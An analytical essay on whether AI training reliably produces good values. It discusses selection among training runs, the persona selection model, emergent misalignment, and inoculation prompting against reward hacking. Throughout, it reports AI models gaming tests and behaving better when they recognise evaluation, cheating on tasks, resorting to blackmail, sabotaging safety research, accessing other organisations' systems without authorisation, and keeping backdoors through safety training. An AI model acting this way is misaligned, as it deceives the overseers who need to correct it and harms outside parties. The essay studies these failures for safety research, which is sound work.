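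Discarding failures also works less well if training ideas tend to succeed or fail together, as a commenter on the first post expected. Take the extreme case, in which there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. With the same test, if *k* models fail before one passes, the odds that the passing model is aligned are

1 to 9ᵏ.

If the first model passes, the chance is 50%. After one failure it is 10%, and after two it is about 1%. An outsider who sees only the model that passed can't tell which of these cases occurred. Developers publish long reports on the models they release but seldom say how many runs they abandoned.

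Whether a company releases a model seems to depend more on what the model can do than on what it values. Anthropic did not give Mythos Preview a general release, although it described the model as its best-aligned so far. When it released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported a similar level of misaligned behaviour to that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also released the successor, Mythos 5.1, even though that model did slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's tests. A new model therefore seems to pass if it behaves about as well as recent ones. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company revealed an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic can learn from such a model and reuse its training setup even if the public never gets access, so holding a model back doesn't filter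 out its setup.

Outside evaluators provide another, limited check. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, examined an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi had the impression that METR could not run many tests. The conclusions he quotes cover what the model could do, such as whether it could fully automate AI research, but not what it cared about. He also noticed that some safety scores had fallen, but he was not worried because most remained very high and he suspected that some of the scoring was wrong.

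### Compared with natural selection

| | Natural selection on human brains | Developers' selection among AI setups |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | Roughly a billion lives over two million years | Many small experiments, few full-sized models |
| Length of the test | A lifetime, including raising children | Hours to weeks before use, then monitoring during use |
| Range of conditions | Whatever our ancestors met, including chances to cheat in secret | Written scenarios and ordinary use |
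| What is scored | Surviving descendants | Observed honesty, helpfulness and other behaviour |

The figure of a billion assumes 10,000 breeding individuals and 25-year generations, which gives 800 million lives. Developers run far fewer full-sized trials, but each new setup is usually a modified version of one that worked. Anthropic relies on this similarity when it argues that, because earlier models showed no sign of dangerous goals, its way of training tends not to produce them. It rightly gave this evidence of local robustness less weight for Mythos Preview, because the jump in capability was larger than usual.

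Even a small number of trials can help. Keeping the best of 1,000 candidates amounts to about ten bits of selection, because 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. A defender of shard theory argued for optimism on this basis, since the kindest person in a thousand is only ten bits away from the typical one. If training setups vary as much as people do, developers could gain a lot from a modest search. But they would have to recognise the kindest candidate, and the one that is best at appearing kind might score higher.

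Developers can at least score honesty directly, but they have trouble seeing enough behaviour to score. Suppose a model does something terrible once in 10,000 sessions. The chance that it never happens in 2,300 test sessions is

(1 − 1/10,000)²³⁰⁰ ≈ 79%.

In a million real conversations, it would happen about a hundred times. Monitoring during use can therefore reveal failures that an audit of this size would probably miss, and developers can use what they find to change the next model.

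Someone has to notice an AI system's failures before they can be filtered out. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It found three of them after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. The search missed some transcripts, so the company discovered the fourth incident, from January, only after coming across them in August. Natural selection doesn't require anyone to notice failures, because an animal that makes a fatal mistake leaves no more descendants.

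### Values that the tests do not reach

However many tests developers run, they can select only on behaviour that the tests bring out. Let *A* and *B* be two setups. After a model passes the tests, the odds that it came from *A* are

Pr(*A* | pass) / Pr(*B* | pass) = [Pr(*A*) / Pr(*B*)] × [Pr(pass | *A*) / Pr(pass | *B*)].

If *A* and *B* produce models that behave identically in every test, the last ratio is 1 and the tests don't change the odds. Suppose *A* produces a model that is always honest, and *B* produces one that is honest only when a lie could be discovered. If a lie could be discovered in every test scenario, both models will be honest in all of them, so 10,000 scenarios can't distinguish them any better than ten.

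Natural selection has the same weakness. Before contraception, a person who wanted sex and cared for the resulting children could leave as many descendants as a person who wanted descendants for their own sake. Selection kept the first kind of motive, and the difference became obvious only once contraception was available.

AI tests can also fail because the model recognises them as tests. Tangermann's *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble* quotes Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which says that the model recognised many of its alignment tests and then generally behaved "unusually well". *Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Anthropic looked for the same suspicion inside that model's network and found it in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. When researchers suppressed the internal signals of suspicion, the model behaved slightly worse. Suppressing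 them in a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, increased deception by more than it had in earlier models. At least some of the good behaviour in tests therefore seems to depend on the model recognising the test. Our ancestors faced no equivalent tests, because selection acted on their whole lives.

Pessimists worry most that a powerful system would seize control if it could. Developers can't safely test this directly, because they would have to give the system a real opportunity to do it. Instead, they have to infer its motives from cases where less is at stake.

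Anthropic accepts that training can produce bad behaviour even when the data shows no sign of it. For instance, each example might be harmless while the collection is unbalanced. But it expects scattered bad habits in particular contexts rather than a consistent hidden plan, and considers such habits less dangerous at current levels of capability. The formula above gives no reason to expect a hidden plan either. It only implies that if some setups do produce one, passing the tests may not make it less likely that a given setup is one of them.

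### Inheriting values from human writing

Perhaps AI systems don't need to pass evolution's filter because they can learn from creatures that did. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how this could work in language models. It starts in pretraining, when a network learns to predict text. One of the paper's examples is a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. Predicting what David does next requires some representation of his ambition and his loyalty. After training on vast numbers of such passages, the network can continue the words of many characters, or personas, including kind ones.

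Marks and colleagues propose that post-training, the later stage of reinforcement, mostly changes which persona the network adopts as the assistant. An answer counts as evidence about what sort of character would give it, so roughly

Pr(persona | answers) ∝ Pr(persona) × Pr(answers | persona).

The first term on the right comes from human writing. The people who wrote the text had brains that evolution had filtered and lived in societies that had survived, so the network may learn what a decent person is from the text instead of having to develop the idea from crude rewards. If a tenth of the available personas are decent, finding one takes only three or four bits of selection. That could be true even if only one configuration in a million would develop compassion from rewards and experience the way a child does.

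There is good evidence that assistants draw on human characters. Marks and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues, who found a pattern of internal activity that tracks how much a model is acting as an assistant. The pattern exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. Some of the mistakes assistants make also suggest human characters. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Developers are unlikely to have rewarded claims like that in training.

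Human writing is also full of bad examples. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* lists cheating, bias, deception and overconfidence among the traits models can pick up from it. Claude models have resorted to blackmail in some tests, and Anthropic believes that they learned this in pretraining and that post-training failed to suppress it. Fictional machines such as HAL 9000 are poor role models too. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about its secret goal, it continued with "making paperclips", a stock example in stories about AI takeover. Someone still has to choose among the personas by their behaviour.

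Human judgements are a second route. As Pope suggested, engineers can train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. In the usual method, it gives each answer a score *r*, and

Pr(people prefer *A* to *B*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

If *A* scores two points more than *B*, the reward model predicts that people will choose *A* about 88% of the time. Engineers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. They don't have to reconstruct human reward circuitry, because the people comparing the answers already have it. But those people can judge only the answers they see, and the reward model learns to predict their approval even when it is mistaken, so a confident wrong answer that fools them earns the same reward as a correct one.

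### Does imitating kindness produce it?

A network can predict what a kind person would do without being kind, just as a novelist can write a convincing saint without being one. The inheritance reply holds only if the imitation determines what the system does, including in situations nobody has tested.

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on how the network relates to the assistant. At one end, the network is like an operating system, with no aims of its own, and the assistant is a character running on it. Engineers would then only need to make the character kind. At the other end, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature with its own goals that wears the assistant as a mask. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* points out that the effect of any alignment method depends on how much of a model's behaviour its persona explains.

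I find it easiest to see the difficulty in an intermediate case that Marks and colleagues describe.

Suppose developers reward a chatbot for keeping users engaged. The network might learn to switch between personas until it finds one that holds the user's attention. Each persona could be decent and have no desire to hook users, but the system as a whole would behave as though it wanted to. Examining the personas one at a time would not reveal the problem.

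The evidence so far is mixed. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, it treated the request as a fragment of a computer file and continued the file. A plain text predictor would do the same, so this is some evidence against a hidden agent with consistent goals. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message in which a coin flip decided between a probability puzzle and a request for help poisoning a city's water. It chose the result that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across many versions of this experiment, the same network before post-training chose the two results about equally often. Post-training had apparently made the assistant's preferences influence text it was supposed to write as the user. Marks and colleagues don't think such findings settle the question.

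The balance may also shift as post-training grows. Networks can learn superhuman chess by reinforcement alone, without any human games, and the goal-directed behaviour of networks trained this way can't come from human characters. Marks and colleagues did not notice the persona account becoming less accurate during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but they think it could. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* expresses the same doubt. The more a system's motives come from reinforcement, the less it can rely on what it inherited from human text, and the more the selection argument applies to it.

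Inherited values may also need to be maintained. If Byrnes is right, human sympathy lasts because inborn rewards keep reinforcing it. A language model has no such inborn rewards to maintain its inherited honesty, so that honesty could erode if engineers reward other behaviour during training, including cheating that their checks miss.

Finally, human writing mostly describes creatures with one body, limited power and continuous memories. Marks and colleagues note that fiction has few examples of characters who are comfortable with being switched off or who coordinate with many copies of themselves. They recommend writing stories in which AI systems handle these situations well and adding them to the training data. That may well help, but the values in those stories have not been through evolution or been tried in any human society.

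## How much do the values of trained AI models depend on training details?

Engineers can retrain a network as often as their budget allows, changing one detail each time, whereas nobody can raise the same child twice. These experiments test robustness without relying on inferences from human development. Their results depend on what the researchers measured, because nobody can observe a model's values directly.

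### Preferences, choices and conduct

The simplest method is to ask. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They assumed that a model's liking for an outcome varies from one answer to the next along a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The chance that the model prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 is then

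Φ((*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²)),

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose outcome 1 about 84% of the time. The formula fitted large models better than small ones. The largest models seldom went round in circles, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1% of the trios that the researchers sampled.

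A model with consistent preferences about hypothetical outcomes may not act on them. When the same researchers asked the models open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their top-ranked option only a little over 60% of the time. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compares the values that ten models endorsed in a questionnaire with their decisions in 3,000 everyday dilemmas, and finds only a loose match. The match was no closer for the 47 people in the study.

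Preferences also shift with the deployment context. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) analyzed more than 1.2 million choices by five models in five contexts, and found that the context changed the models' preferences far more than rewording the question or reordering the options did. This is some evidence against a model having a single fixed set of values, and shard theory would predict it.

Researchers can also watch what a model does, for instance by giving it a chance to cheat, which is closer to what people care about. But a low rate of cheating may reflect a lack of skill, because a model can't exploit a loophole it fails to find. A model that recognises the test may also behave better than usual.

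These weaknesses matter less when a change in training makes a large difference to the measure, because something that affects behaviour must then depend on that change. An unchanged measure is weaker evidence, because the model may still behave differently in situations that nobody tested.

Researchers also need to know how much results vary between runs of the same training recipe. Each run depends on a random seed, a number that fixes chance details such as the starting parameters and the order of the data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a team that had attributed differences in accuracy to its training recipes before running any recipe twice. When it did, the variation between runs was about twice the benchmark's sampling error of 3.4 percentage points. Many experiments on values also run each recipe only once.

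### Bad code and bad character

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models, which means they trained finished models further, on a small dataset of an assistant writing code with security holes that the user had not asked for. The resulting models praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this spread from narrow training to broad misconduct emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues revisited the finding in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) and reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time after such training, and 65% when the questions resembled coding tasks.

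As a control, Betley's team trained other models on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user wanted the code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. These models behaved normally on the standard questions, though only the requests in their training data were different.

This makes sense if, as Marks and colleagues propose, each answer counts as evidence about what sort of character would give it. Suppose a decent persona starts out 99 times as likely as a malicious one. The decent persona slips unrequested security holes into 2% of its programs, and the malicious one into 80%. Each insecure program then multiplies the odds of malice by 40, so after two of them the malicious persona is about 16 times as likely as the decent one. If the user asked for the security holes, both personas would supply them equally often, and the odds would not change.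 This example illustrates how a few words in a prompt could matter more than the behaviour that training reinforces, though training does not literally perform this calculation.

Forgetting may also explain part of the effect, since further training on anything can overwrite the good behavior a developer taught a model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but even the upvoted answers caused some. The team also checked whether misaligned models revert to how the network behaved before its developer turned it into an assistant. Across individual questions, the misaligned models' harmlessness scores correlated with the earlier network's at only about 0.3 or less on average, so reversion can't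 fully explain the misalignment.

Some training details matter little. Zhang and colleagues varied the learning rate schedule while training a model on risky financial advice. They looked for a schedule that would let the model learn the advice equally well with less damage to its general conduct, but found none that made a meaningful difference. The subject of the bad advice may not matter much either. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models gave misaligned answers to unrelated prompts 26.8% of the time after training on bad medical advice, 34.5% after bad financial advice and 27.3% after bad sports advice.

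The model that receives the training seems to matter more. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports on eight open models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Their susceptibility to misalignment varied substantially, with no clear relation to size. Deception rose fairly consistently, while other kinds of misconduct rose in some models but not others. However, the researchers trained each of the 104 combinations only once, so they can't separate differences between models from the effects of random seeds.

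Details that look trivial can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained one model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The risky advice misaligned it, but as few as 40 safe examples restored its good behaviour, and a second round of risky advice then had little effect. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. Much of the original effect therefore came from the length of the answers, although a reader might have concluded that good character is easy to restore and hard to lose.

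So far, changes to the training data, such as adding bad advice, seem to matter more than changes to the configuration, such as a new learning-rate schedule. Pope's example of the blind is consistent with this. Blind children learn from different data than sighted children, but it is about the same decent people, whereas the fine-tuned models learned from examples of someone behaving badly.

### When the prompt permits cheating

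Fine-tuning on malicious code is an artificial way to corrupt a model, but ordinary training can produce reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack the reward in coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and pretend to share their developers' aims.

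When the researchers changed the prompt to tell the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, the model still learned to hack, but its misconduct was mostly limited to hacking. Dubiński and colleagues put the reduction in broader misalignment at 75% to 90%, and note that Anthropic has begun using this method, inoculation prompting, to train Claude models.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both results independently. They gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that the way to pass was to cheat, and rewarded the model for passing. After only 24 training steps, models that had learned to hack did so nearly every time and were clearly more misaligned in other situations, such as one where they could frame a colleague for breaking the law. Models trained with an inoculation prompt also hacked, but in other situations they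 behaved about as well as models that had never learned to hack.

Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model beforehand that reward hacking was permitted, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that portrayed hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model came to speak well of hacking and defended it in debate. Yet when it later learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. On an average of ten measures of misconduct, the four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents had no effect, the four highest scores would all fall in the document group only once in 126 times, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

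The result is a reason for caution about the proposal to improve AI systems by training them on stories about well-behaved ones. A model can learn a text's message and repeat it when questioned, yet still generalise from later training as if it had learned something else. The method worked when the documents created a new association between reward hacking and particular ethical views, but failed when they had to overturn the association between cheating and bad character that the model had already learned from human writing. Stories might therefore work better for situations that existing fiction rarely covers.

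Jose and Stastny mention a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts in the models it tested. Even where the prompts work, the misconduct may return with the right cue. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that explained the behaviour. The model behaved well on other questions until that prompt reappeared. It then gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had been trained on its own false answers, and 21.6% if it had been trained on another model's. So the wording of a prompt can determine both where a model misbehaves and how far the misbehaviour spreads.

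### One dataset, ten seeds

One participant in the online discussions objected to optimism about training. They argued that training quite firmly determines how a system thinks, but that what the system wants depends on accidents such as which habits it learned first. For example, a reward for kind answers in English also reinforces the use of English, and people expect the system to value kindness rather than English mainly because they value kindness themselves.

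Dubiński and colleagues came close to testing this in another experiment. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography without naming him, such as one expressing a fondness for Wagner, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The training prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They repeated the training with ten seeds and set aside one run in which the persona appeared in ordinary use despite the prompt.

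When tested with the prompt used in training, the other models claimed to be Hitler nearly 100% of the time. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from 0% to 90% across models. The seed therefore hardly mattered in the situation training had covered, but could make a very large difference in a slightly different one. We would expect this pattern if the objection is right. However, a dataset built to hide a strange persona is an extreme case, and a different inoculation prompt gave much more uniform results.

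Pretraining appears to depend less on the seed. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel compared networks that differed only in their seeds (*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, 2025). Their predictions first became more alike and then diverged. Larger networks later converged again, but the smallest never did. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) summarises related work in which training was broadly stable across seeds, though a few runs were outliers and the seed left lasting traces in the finished model.

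If this holds for values, larger models should start post-training with a similar set of human characters regardless of the seed, and chance should matter more when a small amount of later training selects among them. But similar predictions don't guarantee similar values. Fehlauer and colleagues found that networks agreed sooner and more reliably on common and grammatical words than on rare words and words that carry content. Networks could therefore agree closely on average but still disagree on the words they would use to express a moral view.

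### Does trained character last?

A value that the next round of training erases is fragile in another way. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They trained three models on mixtures of the two groups' answers, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. A model's leaning towards group 1 was

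*n*₁ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂),

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ count its matches with each group's majority answer.

Small changes in the mixture produced graded changes in the models' leaning, as Pope would expect. When the models reasoned before answering, their leaning roughly followed the mixture. When they answered directly, a modest majority in the data became a larger one in their answers. The size of this increase depended more on the training method than on the model or the pair of groups.

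The training method also determined whether a leaning could be undone. Liu and colleagues compared three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model copies sample answers. In direct preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In the form of reinforcement learning they used, it generates several answers and learns from the differences in their rewards. They began with copies of one model whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. Another round of supervised fine-tuning, on a roughly balanced set of answers, brought every copy back to the middle. Direct preference optimisation left a strong leaning nearly intact unless the opposing group had a clear majority in the data. When training included reinforcement learning, no mixture of data could restore the balance for some starting points.

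A likely reason is that reinforcement can strengthen only answers that the model gives. Suppose a model chooses the Republican answer 99% of the time, and each training step compares eight of its attempts at a question. The chance that all eight are Republican is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. In those steps every attempt gets the same reward, so the model learns nothing. An early preference can therefore persist without the model planning to preserve it. Shard theory similarly predicts that people tend to avoid experiences that would change them.

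The same mechanism would protect a bad preference as well as a good one. Dubiński and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. Its rate of misaligned answers to standard questions fell almost to zero. But when asked to format its answers as code, it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without that request. They also cite an earlier experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained models to misbehave when given a secret signal, and the behaviour survived several kinds of safety training.

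Good character has not always lasted as well as the survey opinions in Liu's experiment. Jose and Stastny cite work by Korbak and colleagues, who added alignment training between pretraining and post-training and found that its effects often did not survive post-training. So there is no general answer to whether trained values persist. Survey opinions are also simpler than character, and nobody has run the equivalent of Liu's experiment on honesty or concern for others.

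### Why do separate models agree?

The results above show how far deliberate changes can move a model, but models from different companies did not end up far apart on several measures, which suggests that values are not delicate in every respect. *Utility Engineering* reports that the preferences of the 23 models grew more alike across model families as the models became more capable. A simple calculation also predicted a model's preferences from its internal activity, more accurately in larger models. Mazeika's team suspects that learning from overlapping text leads large networks to evaluate the world in similar ways, just as it leads them to describe it in similar ways.

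The ten models in *Knowing But Not Doing* agreed even more closely. Their decisions in the dilemmas correlated at 0.99 or higher for every pair, regardless of whether the developers were American. The average human profile also correlated with the average model profile at 0.99. *Are We Aligned?* (2025) examined how 23 models ranked values such as fairness and safety, and found high correlations within model families and often between them.

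These high correlations appear to compare profiles of ten broad values, averaged over thousands of dilemmas, which can hide many disagreements about particular ones. If most dilemmas offer a chance to be considerate and few offer a chance to seize power, almost any respondent will look more considerate than power-hungry. The measures are also weak evidence of how models behave, since two models can rank honesty equally high and cheat at very different rates.

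The models also did not converge on values that most people would endorse. Mazeika's team calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Such a model may deny having these preferences when asked directly, and inferring them from forced choices may exaggerate how much the model would act on them. But if the choices reflect anything real, a process can consistently produce similar values that are not good.

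Work on emergent misalignment has found a similar agreement. Rao and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that different harmful datasets push a model's internal activity in much the same direction. It is apparently easier to train a network to be generally bad than to teach it one narrow bad habit. If so, broad misconduct is itself a robust outcome of training, since many different datasets lead to it. Rao and colleagues are cautious about such internal evidence because other reported signatures did not consistently track their model's behavior.

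### Cheating rates in December 2026

Models differ much more in their measured conduct. In December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, launched a public tracker of AI agents' behavior, which includes 25 scenarios in which an agent could cheat on its task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8%, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0%.

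Other tests of cheating give different rates. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 somewhat older models on tasks with tempting shortcuts.

| Test | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's tracker | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% |
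| CheatBench (Center for AI Safety) | Claude Opus 5.5, 11% | Grok, 78% |
| Reward Hacking Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0% | DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 13.9% |

The tests give reasonably similar results for which models cheat most, but not for how much they cheat. A model's rank also depends on the kind of misconduct. Two Google models did best on Gray Swan's test of whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent.

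The eightfold difference in cheating between the two Gemini models does not isolate the effect of any one training detail. The models belong to different generations, and Google has not published a list of everything that changed between them. Google says in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* that it has been working to curb fabrication and that Neon fabricated less than any of its earlier models in an internal test. That work may have reduced the cheating, but so might different data, better-built training tasks, or a greater ability to finish the work honestly or to notice a test. Each model is also a single training run, so nobody outside Google can tell how much its cheating rate would have changed with another seed.

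The tracker therefore shows that training setups in commercial use lead to very different conduct, but not which part of the setup is responsible. Thaman's 13 models include a better-matched pair, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3. Both come from the same pretrained network, but DeepSeek trained R1-Zero further with reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero cheated more than any of the others. This suggests that reinforcement learning is a cause, although V3 had its own post-training, so the two models differ in more than one respect.

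### Twenty-three models or one?

How much does the agreement between models prove? Statisticians have a formula for a similar problem. If *n* measurements share influences that give every pair a correlation of *ρ*, their average is only as informative as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent measurements. With 23 models and a *ρ* of 0.5, that is fewer than two. With a *ρ* of 0.9, it is about 1.1.

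*ρ* stands for how much the models resemble each other because of what they share. Their similarity alone can't reveal it, because they would agree just as closely if nearly every kind of training led to the same values. Shared mistakes are some evidence of a high *ρ*, since models that had each worked something out independently would have less reason to go wrong in the same way. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four model families on the features of 300 writing systems and found that their errors were biased in the same directions, which it attributes to the web text that all four had learned from. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), models' ratings of recorded school lessons were much closer to one another than to human experts' ratings. Neither study concerns moral values, but both suggest that *ρ* is high.

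Models also inherit values directly from each other. Developers often train a small model on the output of a larger one. Liu and colleagues found that the small model picks up the larger one's political leanings, even when the output includes no questions about opinions. Two models may therefore share values because they inherited them from the same model, rather than because each developed them separately.

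Developers add a filter by releasing only models that passed their tests. Researchers filter too, but often in favor of models and data that are more likely to go wrong. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes trying to train models to exploit loopholes in coding problems. Alibaba's Qwen 3 models learned slowly and seldom carried the habit over to new problems unless the prompt asked for it. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily, so EleutherAI decided to concentrate on those. Rao and colleagues similarly chose financial advice because earlier work had found that it misaligned models most. These choices are sensible, but they make fragile models and harmful data more common in the literature than in the world, just as psychiatrists see more of the brain-injured patients who turned out badly.

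Pope could reply that a narrow sample is the right one to study, because the next AI systems will probably be built with the same narrow range of methods. That is fair as long as developers keep to those methods. But those methods have already produced GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose rates of cheating in Gray Swan's scenarios differ by a factor of almost 80.
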